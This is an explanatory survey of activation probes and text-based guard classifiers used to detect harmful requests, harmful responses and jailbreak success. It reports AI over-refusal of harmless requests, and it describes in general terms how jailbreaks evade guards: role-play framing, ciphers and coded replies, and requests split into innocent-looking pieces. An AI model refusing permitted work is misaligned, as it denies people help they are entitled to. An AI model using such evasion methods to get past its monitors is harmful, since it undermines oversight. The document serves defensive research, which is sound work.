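# Activation probes and text-based guard classifiers as predictors of harmful outputs and jailbreak success

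## What the detectors are asked to predict

Developers use activation probes and text-based guards to detect misuse of a large language model, because training the model to refuse dangerous requests fails often enough to matter. A text-based guard is a separate model that reads a prompt, a response or both and labels the text safe or unsafe. An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers the protected model computes while processing the conversation, and it leaves that model unchanged. Both usually produce a score, and whoever runs the service decides what happens when the score is high, such as blocking the reply or running a slower check that uses more compute.

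"Predicting harm" can refer to several tasks, and a detector that does well at one may do badly at another. The differences are easiest to see by following a request through the model.

### From prompt to response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before a request reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the reply should begin. The operator may also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the whole conversation. The model converts every token into a long vector of numbers and revises that vector in each of its layers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the revision at layer $l$ for the token at position $t$ as

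$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t)$$

The vector $h$ is the activation, also called the hidden state. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term is a small neural network that processes the result. Information doesn't flow from later tokens to earlier ones. As Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, the last token of the request is therefore the first place where an activation can reflect the whole request.

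The reply starts at the end of the template, where the model turns the last layer's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, often at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Because of the random draw, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on another. Since the first token comes directly from an activation, a classifier with access to the activations might be able to predict what the reply will be before any of it is generated.

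### Refusals and jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, typically with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program, and gets a lecture about violence. Refusals are uncommon in everyday traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives rates of 2.3%, 2.7% and 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. WildChat's makers had removed toxic prompts, but some harmful ones may remain, so some of those refusals may be correct.

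A jailbreak is a way of writing a prompt meant to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some add odd-looking tokens that a search algorithm has found to work. Others give a respectable-sounding reason for the request, hide it in a role-play or a cipher, or build up to it over several turns. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, defines the attacker's aim as finding the prompt that maximises the probability of a response that a judge would say meets the harmful goal. Success under this definition is probabilistic and depends on the response. If a detector is in place, the attacker has to get past both it and the model's training.

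### Four labels

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a neighbour's locked front door without leaving marks. The table shows several versions of this invented request and several possible replies.

| Request | Reply | Request harmful? | Model refuses? | Jailbreak succeeds? | Response harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's door, asked plainly | Declines | Yes | Yes | None tried | No |
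| The user's own door, after losing the key | Declines | No | Yes | None tried | No |
| The neighbour's door, as a play in which an old burglar teaches an apprentice | A moody monologue with no usable method | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same play | A working method, spoken by the burglar | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The neighbour's door, asked plainly | A working method | Yes | No | None tried | Yes |

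A detector of harmful requests should flag every row except the second, while a detector of harmful responses should flag only the last two. An operator looking for users with bad intentions needs the request detector, because it also flags the burglar whose request was refused. The response detector is enough for an operator who only wants to keep dangerous text from getting out.

An annotator can assign the first label from the text alone, without knowing which model will receive the request. The other three can be assigned only after a particular model has answered, and models differ a great deal. Mishra and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models the same 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts. The models refused between 198 and 340 of the harmful prompts and between 23 and 123 of the harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design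 prompts under one system prompt and found a wider spread, with refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some of that spread may not come from the models themselves. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign that the refusals came from something in the company's service rather than from case-by-case reasoning by the model.

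The same model may refuse a request in one context and comply with it in another. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked models for unflattering verdicts on classes of institutions. Anthropic's Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time just after refusing a more extreme version of the request. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking for the more extreme version first lowered compliance from 24.7% to 1.7%. A detector that receives only the final request cannot predict these differences.

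Researchers have often treated "the model did not refuse" as if it meant "the jailbreak succeeded". Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how badly this can go wrong. They tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their own scoring rule gives zero to a refusal and otherwise averages two ratings between 0 and 1, for how specific and how convincing the answer is:

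$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

They then compared automated scoring methods with human ratings of the same responses. The crudest method, searching replies for refusal phrases, overstated jailbreak success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of the jailbreaks also correlated negatively with the human ranking.

One reason for empty answers is that a jailbreak can damage the model's performance. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse mathematics questions with checkable answers, then jailbreaking them. Accuracy dropped by up to 92% with some attacks and hardly at all with others. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the loss shrinks as models become more capable, which makes it less reassuring.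 Recent work still has the labelling problem. Mishra and colleagues also identified refusals by their phrases, and an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently.

In the Python example, both the lecture and the correct answer are harmless, so a response-harm label cannot show whether the model refused. Rao and colleagues therefore trained their guard on prompt harm, refusal and response harm as three separate tasks. *GLiGuard* (2026), a more recent guard, also predicts refusal separately, but then uses fixed rules to set some labels based on others. It marks a response safe if it detects a refusal, which is sensible. It also marks a prompt unsafe if it detects any jailbreak technique, which is more debatable because people can apply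 these techniques to harmless questions. Mishra and colleagues' tests include 300 such prompts.

The labels are all less certain than they look in a table. Three people independently annotated Rao and colleagues' test set, and their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for response harm. Refusal is the easiest of the three to recognise. Accuracy on the other two is measured against labels that people disagree about a fair amount.

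### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Whatever label a detector predicts, it gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold that the operator picks. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, uses the two standard measures, recall (the share of harmful cases flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged). Lowering the threshold never reduces either measure and usually raises both.

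Higher recall does not necessarily mean a better detector, because loosening the same detector's threshold can raise recall while also flagging more harmless sessions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied monitors for agents, which are language models that act through tools and that an attacker can redirect with planted instructions. One monitor, using the decision rule it was released with, caught 84.7% of attacks and flagged 22.1% of harmless sessions. With a stricter threshold, it caught 76.9% of attacks and flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions.

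The same distinction applies to a model's own refusals, which act as a detector with a built-in threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, ran 13 models under system prompts with different priorities. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The models' ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones changed much less, and in no consistent direction, so the prompts mostly moved the threshold.

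Researchers use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Suppose one detector scores half of all harmful cases above every harmless one and scores the other half at random. Another scores every harmful case above three quarters of the harmless cases and below the remaining quarter. Both have an AUC of 0.75. If the operator can tolerate flagging only one harmless request in a thousand, the first detector catches half of the misuse and the second catches none. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives strict thresholds more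 weight by computing the area on a logarithmic scale between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%.

### When misuse is rare

Strict thresholds matter because most people who use a chatbot are not trying to do harm. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000 harmless requests. Of some 1,090 alarms, about 8% are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of cases that are harmful, the share of alarms that are right, known as precision, is

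$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that assess the risk of violence, derives a requirement from this formula. For half the alarms to be right when 1% of cases are real, the tool must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a real case as any other case. When one case in 10,000 is real, as in the example, the factor rises to 9,999. The imagined detector's factor is 900, and to reach 9,999 at the same recall it would need a false positive rate of roughly 0.009%.

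The AUC does not reflect any of this, because it does not depend on how rare the harmful cases are. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had a respectable AUC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, 200 times the rate in the example above, the detector would still produce about 12 false alarms for every true one at its chosen threshold.

Comparing a probe with a guard therefore means little unless both have the same low false positive rate. A common measure is recall at a false positive rate of 1%, which *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses for detectors of planted instructions. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also uses 5% and 10%. Even 1% is high for the example, where it would mean 10,000 false alarms. Mishra and colleagues instead set each detector's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the protected model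 itself refused, then count the harmful prompts it catches.

Comparing false positive rates also requires testing the detectors on the same harmless cases. At a single threshold, the detector with the AUC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of a harder set. It matters when the threshold was chosen, too. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless cases it then reports on, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose a threshold before the traffic arrives.

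## How text-based guards judge a conversation

Suppose again that a user asks for a play in which an old burglar teaches an apprentice to open a neighbour's front door, and the chatbot replies with a method that works. Some text-based guards should flag this exchange and others should let it through, because guards receive different parts of a conversation and their makers define harm differently.

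### Llama Guard

Many of today's guards follow the design of *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which Meta released in December 2023. It is a version of Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the Llama 2 language models, trained further to sort conversations into safe and unsafe. Earlier moderation services for online posts each applied one fixed policy, and none distinguished between what a user asks and what an AI system answers.

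For every check, software assembles a long prompt for the guard. The prompt begins with an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the AI system's. It then gives a numbered list of harm categories and describes what each one allows and forbids, followed by the conversation and the required answer format. The original list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The burglar's play belongs under criminal planning, which includes theft.

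The guard answers by generating text. Its first token is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the categories violated. The probability that the guard assigns to "unsafe" as the first token serves as the score:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{first token is "unsafe"} \mid \text{instruction, categories, conversation})$$

Microsoft's catalogue entry for *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a later version, describes the same method, with a threshold that turns the score into a decision.

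Llama Guard was trained on 13,997 prompts, each with a reply. Inan and colleagues took the prompts from an Anthropic dataset and had one of Meta's own models write the replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Members of Meta's red team, whose usual job is to attack the company's models, labelled each prompt and each reply separately. They marked 6,769 prompts and 7,447 replies as unsafe, so at least 678 unsafe replies followed prompts that they considered safe. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a safe question, how to buy a tiger in America, and an AI system that responds with criminal planning by suggesting stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard is an exchange classifier, a guard that judges a response together with the prompt that led to it.

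Nearly half of the training prompts were unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic, so a score of 0.5 does not mean a real user's message has an even chance of being harmful. The categories were also uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts for criminal planning and 89 for suicide and self-harm.

A guard trained on these examples could memorise Meta's six categories and ignore the list in its prompt. To discourage this, Inan and colleagues removed some categories at random from the lists in the training examples. In other examples, they removed exactly the categories that the conversation violated and changed the label to safe. They also shuffled the numbering. They wanted the guard to apply whatever list an operator supplies, without further training.

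### Newer versions and rivals

The newest version, Llama Guard 4, dates from April 2025. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, it has 12 billion parameters and was cut down from a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. Many of Scout's layers contain sixteen specialised subnetworks and a shared one that processes every token. Meta kept only the shared one and trained the resulting model on labelled text and images. The list of categories has grown to 14, including defamation and false information about elections. Meta acknowledges that a guard may lack the up-to-date facts needed to judge these two. Meta did not release its next open-weight model until August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). In November 2026, *PGuard* (2026) still used Llama Guard 4 as a baseline.

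On Meta's own English test set, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful responses and flagged 11% of harmless ones. That false positive rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, although the harmless cases in a safety test set are probably harder to classify than everyday ones. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts prevented more violations than checking responses but also caused more refusals. One likely reason for the extra refusals is that a prompt check also blocks requests that the protected model would have answered harmlessly.

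*TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, covers 18 guards, many of them built in much the same way on other companies' language models. For example, the research institute Ai2 built WildGuard on a Mistral model. Alibaba instead built Qwen3Guard on its own model, Qwen3, and trained it on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. There are also smaller guards, such as *UniGuard* (2026), which has 0.6 billion parameters, and guards with a narrower job, such as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which reads only prompts.

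Qwen3Guard differs from Llama Guard in two useful ways. First, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces a third label, "controversial", for cases on which reasonable policies differ. An operator can treat these cases as safe or unsafe, which amounts to choosing between two thresholds. *PGuard* counts them as unsafe when it tests Qwen3Guard. Second, one variant of Qwen3Guard has a small classifier attached to its own layers and outputs a label after every token, whereas earlier open guards need a complete response. *SalamahBench* (2026) uses the variant that classifies whole texts. That variant also reports a harm category and, for responses, whether the protected model refused.

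### Prompt Guard and prompted judges

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes two small classifiers, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, that label a prompt malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or the attack is likely to work. By this definition, a prompt that tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions and then asks for a pancake recipe is malicious, but the request for the burglar's play is not, unless it also tries to cancel the chatbot's rules. Prompt Guard's output is therefore a poor substitute for a label of harmful intent or jailbreak success, though it may help an operator find people who are testing the defences.

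The classifiers read at most 512 tokens at a time, so an operator has to split a longer prompt and scan the pieces. A small difference in AUC can accompany a large difference in recall at a low false positive rate. On a private test set, the 86-million-parameter version had an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.987 for its predecessor, but recall at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Meta attributes the increase mainly to a new training objective that penalises overconfidence on harmless prompts.

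A prompted judge is a general language model that an operator asks to classify a conversation, with no special training. Its main advantage is that the operator can change the policy by editing the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared three judges based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with classifiers that Anthropic had trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. One judge received only instructions, another reasoned in writing before answering, and the third received 32 worked examples. All three stopped fewer jailbreaks than the trained classifiers and caused more additional refusals of ordinary traffic. They also cost more to run, as expected for a larger model.

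OpenAI has tried to train a model for the task while keeping the flexibility of a prompted judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a written policy and the content as input, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. OpenAI contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which have to infer the policy from labelled examples because it is not part of their input. Llama Guard is somewhere between the two because its prompt includes the categories, but most of its training used one set.

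On OpenAI's internal test, in which a model had to give the right verdict under several policies at once, both models beat gpt-5-thinking, a much more capable general model. On ToxicChat, a public set of real chatbot queries, they did slightly worse than gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform reasoning from the policy. Because the reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computation, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal version examines. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

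### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also start from a written policy, but Anthropic uses it to produce training data. The policy, called a constitution, lists kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. Sharma and colleagues' example constitution, on chemical weapons, blocks help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals and allows high-school chemistry. It also allows plainly harmful requests on other subjects, such as counterfeiting money or planning an assassination. A classifier trained on this constitution should therefore allow the burglar's play.

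A language model without safety training turns the constitution into data by writing requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones and applying known jailbreak techniques, and a language model invents further attacks. Sharma and colleagues also add harmless requests and replies collected from contractors. When attackers find a new weakness, Anthropic can revise the constitution and generate new data without asking people to label thousands of conversations.

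Two classifiers divide the work. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and, like Llama Guard, gives its verdict by predicting a token. The output classifier reads only the reply and updates its score after every token, so that the software can stop a harmful reply partway through. Its training target at each point is the label of the complete reply, which means that it has to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole will be harmful. If $z_t$ is its raw score after token $t$ and $\sigma$ is a function that converts raw scores into probabilities, its prediction during training is

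$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. At first, the classifier learns from each position separately, which keeps training stable. Later, only the highest score so far counts, to match real use, where a single score above the threshold ends the reply.

Stopping a reply partway only helps if it happens early enough. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts and cut off each flagged reply at the point where the output classifier would have intervened. In 117 cases, the text already shown to the user was harmful.

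Most of the added protection comes from the input classifier. On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's human red-teaming, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The 14% figure is low partly because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

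The best-known results come from two different versions of the system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version, which protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, no submitted attack got answers to all ten target questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But this version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was impractical as a product.

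The second version used the smaller classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attacks from 86% to less than 5%. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

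### Judging the prompt and response together

Separate classifiers for prompts and replies can miss dangerous information that is conveyed only by the two together. An attacker can write a prompt that looks harmless and leads to a reply that also looks harmless on its own. The reply might, for example, be in a code that only the prompt explains. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes, but it has to recognise the attempt before the model has written anything.

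Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that exploit this gap, and others that break a request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to put back together. Like other jailbreaks, these attacks can make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another lowered it only to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues infer from the difference that attackers could probably find methods that reduce capability even less.

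Cunningham and colleagues used an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt before the reply begins, then reads the reply alongside the prompt in batches of tokens as the model generates it. A coded reply is easier to recognise next to the prompt that sets up the code. The classifier can also catch a request scattered in pieces that it missed in the prompt, because the model often puts the pieces together at the start of its reply. Llama Guard's response check had included the prompt since 2023, but only for complete replies. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier worked well as an exchange classifier without special training.

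They then had red-teamers attack both designs, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer on a list of expected details.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
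|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.01871 | 0.00885 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions at half detail | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost of the guard | 100% | 150% |

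The discovery rate fell by more than half, but the exchange classifier's rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If every query had had the same small chance of success against both systems, the exchange classifier would still have accounted for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers affect the outcome much more than the models do.

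Other evidence makes it more likely that the improvement was real. The exchange classifier refused less production traffic, so a lower blocking threshold cannot explain the result. A later system with two exchange classifiers in sequence had a similar vulnerability rate, at five in 569,000 queries, although the questions and rewards had changed. The exchange classifier needed more compute because it checked replies with a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 instead of a smaller one. Anthropic has since reduced the compute needed, partly by adding an activation probe.

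### The protected model's internal state

All of these guards, including the exchange classifier, work from text. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which studies how signs of harmful intent develop across a model's layers, compares its method with four guards and notes that none of them had access to the protected model's activations. A guard has its own activations, and some guards feed these to a classifier, but they reflect how the guard processes the text, which may be quite different from how the protected model processes it.

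If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, a prompt guard computes a score $g(x)$ and an exchange classifier computes $g(x, y)$. Neither formula contains the protected model, so a guard gives the same text the same score whichever model is answering. Mishra and colleagues' 15 models differed widely in which harmful prompts they refused. When one model refuses a prompt and another complies, a prompt guard's single score can't correctly predict both outcomes. The score can still correlate with the outcome, because most models refuse the most blatant requests. An exchange classifier avoids this problem by scoring the response as well, but part of the harmful text may already exist by then.

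*HaloGuard 1.0* notes that an operator can update or recalibrate a guard without changing the model it protects, because the two are separate. The same guard can also protect a model that the operator can access only through another company's service, where activations are usually unavailable.

A guard is limited by its own abilities, however. If the protected model can follow an unusual cipher and a smaller guard can't, the guard has to score text it can't understand. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same limit on false positives.

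## How a probe judges a conversation from the model's activations

The simplest kind of activation probe multiplies the numbers in the protected model's activations by fixed weights and adds up the results.

### The linear probe

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. If $h$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant, then

$$\text{score} = \sigma(z), \qquad z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

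The sum $z$, called the logit, can be any number. The function $\sigma$ converts it into a score between 0 and 1, and a logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5.

Suppose that activations had only three numbers, and that training had produced the weights (1.5, 0.5, −1) and the constant −1. For a request with the activation (2, −1, 0.5), the logit is

$$1.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-1) + (-1) \times 0.5 - 1 = 1$$

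and the score is 0.73. Another request, with the activation (0.5, 1, 1), has a logit of −0.75 and a score of 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the first request and passes the second. Real activations are much longer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, worked with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers each.

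To find the weights, a developer runs labelled conversations through the protected model, records the activations, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p) = -y \log p - (1-y) \log (1-p)$$

where $p$ is the score and $y$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. If the first request above is harmful, its loss is 0.31. If it is harmless, the loss is 1.31, and training will change the weights to lower its score.

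Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) explain in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that a developer can also compute $w$ without gradual adjustment, by subtracting the average activation of one class from the average of the other. The probe then measures how far an activation lies along the direction $w$. A refinement corrects for the directions in which activations vary a lot within each class.

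A weighted sum cannot express every rule. Suppose one number in the activation indicates a locked door and another indicates that the house belongs to someone else. A linear probe can add the two, but it can't make the lock count only when the house is someone else's unless the protected model has already combined them. McKenzie and colleagues note that models represent some concepts in an approximately linear way, which is why linear probes can work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Google's Gemini models that depend less on the model having combined the information already. They first pass each activation through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units, which can form its own combinations.

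### Which token

The last token before the reply is the natural place to take the activation, since it can reflect the whole prompt. A probe applied there gives each request one score before the model writes anything.

A probe that reads only the last token can miss signs of harm that appeared earlier. *Before the Last Token* (2026) takes jailbreak prompts that a final-token probe missed and applies the same probe to their earlier tokens. Some of those tokens showed signs of harm that had faded by the end. McKenzie and colleagues also found that their last-token probe did consistently poorly at recognising high-stakes conversations, where the model's output could have serious consequences. These can include innocent medical questions.

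The alternative is to score every token, but a probe trained on last tokens does this poorly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied a direction fitted at the last token to every token and kept the highest score, and detection got worse in every case. The test didn't include directions fitted to activations at all positions, so the result doesn't count against probes trained on every token. It does suggest that developers should train a probe on the positions where they will use it. *Before the Last Token* also warns against simply keeping the highest score, because a high score partway through a prompt is not reliable evidence of harm.

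### Which layer

A probe can use a single layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then declined slowly. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through Gemini and did not report comparing it with others. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses layer 48 of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B.

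Anthropic's probes use all the layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose exchange classifier the previous section described, join a token's activations from every layer end to end into one long list:

$$\psi_t = [h_t^1;\, h_t^2;\, \dots;\, h_t^L]$$

A probe that reads all $L$ layers has a weight list $L$ times as long but is otherwise unchanged. More jailbreaks consistently succeeded when probes used fewer layers. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test all-layer probes, so it is unclear how much Gemini's probes would gain from reading every layer.

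The extra layers add more work in training than in use. Kramár and colleagues used one layer, so they could save its activations to disk once and then try many probe designs on them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recomputed the activations of every layer during training because they found that moving them in and out of storage took far longer.

Some designs fall between using one layer and using all of them. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) joins the activations from a chosen subset of layers. The probe in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) summarises the tokens within each layer, then takes a weighted average of the layer summaries. It learns during training how to compute the weights from the summaries. This learned weighting beat plain pooling on three open-weight models.

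Which numbers the probe receives from a layer may also matter. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports better results from probing the attention and MLP terms that a layer adds than from probing the activation $h$ itself.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe that scores every token can pool the scores into one verdict in several ways. In the formulas below, $z_t$ is the probe's logit for token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and the weights $a_t$ add up to 1.

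| Pooling | Logit for the whole text | Tokens that count |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t$ | All, equally |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | The highest-scoring one |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_t \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$ | The highest-scoring run of $M$ tokens |
| Softmax | $\sum_t a_t z_t$, with $a_t$ proportional to $e^{z_t/\phi}$ | All, but high-scoring ones more |
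| Attention | $\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t)$, with $a_t$ proportional to $e^{q \cdot h_t}$ | All, but more those that the weights $q$ favour |

The choice matters most when a short harmful passage sits in a long harmless text. Imagine a document of 10,000 tokens in which 50 tokens ask how to open the neighbour's door. Suppose that each harmless token has a logit of −2 and each harmful one a logit of 4. The mean is

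$$\frac{9{,}950 \times (-2) + 50 \times 4}{10{,}000} = -1.97$$

which is almost the same as for a document with no harmful passage. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the same passage would have raised the mean to 1. A mean probe that works well on short prompts can therefore fail on long ones, and in Google DeepMind's tests it missed 99% of long-context attacks.

The maximum score is 4 however long the document is, but taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely as harmless prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one in 100,000 chance of scoring high by accident, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. At 10,000 tokens the chance is about 10%, and at a million tokens, roughly the longest prompt that Gemini accepts, a false alarm is almost certain.

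Rolling means are a compromise. In a window of 16 tokens, a single harmless token with an unusually high logit of 6 among fifteen at −2 gives a mean of only −1.5, while a window inside the harmful passage has a mean of 4. The window has to suit the length of what it should detect, because a harmful phrase of only four tokens at 4 among twelve at −2 would give a mean of −0.5 and fall below a threshold of 0. Researchers have used windows of 10, 16 and 40 tokens. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* also requires several windows to support a harmful verdict, because individual words, such as the names of dangerous things, can otherwise cause a harmless exchange to be flagged.

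An attention probe learns two sets of weights, $v$ for how harmful a token appears and $q$ for how much it should count. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the important words in a message about laundering money scored high on both, and the probe flagged the message. In another, the word "jammer" scored high on $v$, but $q$ gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", and the probe judged the message low-stakes. This weighting is useful if the stated purpose is true, but it also lets an attacker easily lower the score by claiming a harmless purpose.

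With attention weighting, it takes a longer document to dilute the harmful tokens, but a long enough one still does. If $q \cdot h_t$ is higher by 5 for the harmful tokens in the example, each gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The 50 harmful tokens in the 10,000-token document then have 43% of the total weight, which is enough to make the logit positive. In a million-token document, the same 50 tokens have 0.7% of the weight, and the logit falls to −1.96.

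Kramár and colleagues could have trained their attention probe on long texts, and when they did, it worked well. But this made training 22 times as expensive, mainly because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. They looked instead for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. One of these, MultiMax, has several sets of weights $v_1, \dots, v_H$, takes the highest score for each set, and adds them up. The design they selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result:

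$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation of token $j$ after the small neural network. The full probe has ten sets of weights. In an automated search, a language model rewrote the probe's code about 2,500 times to reduce its error, and this also produced designs that use maxima.

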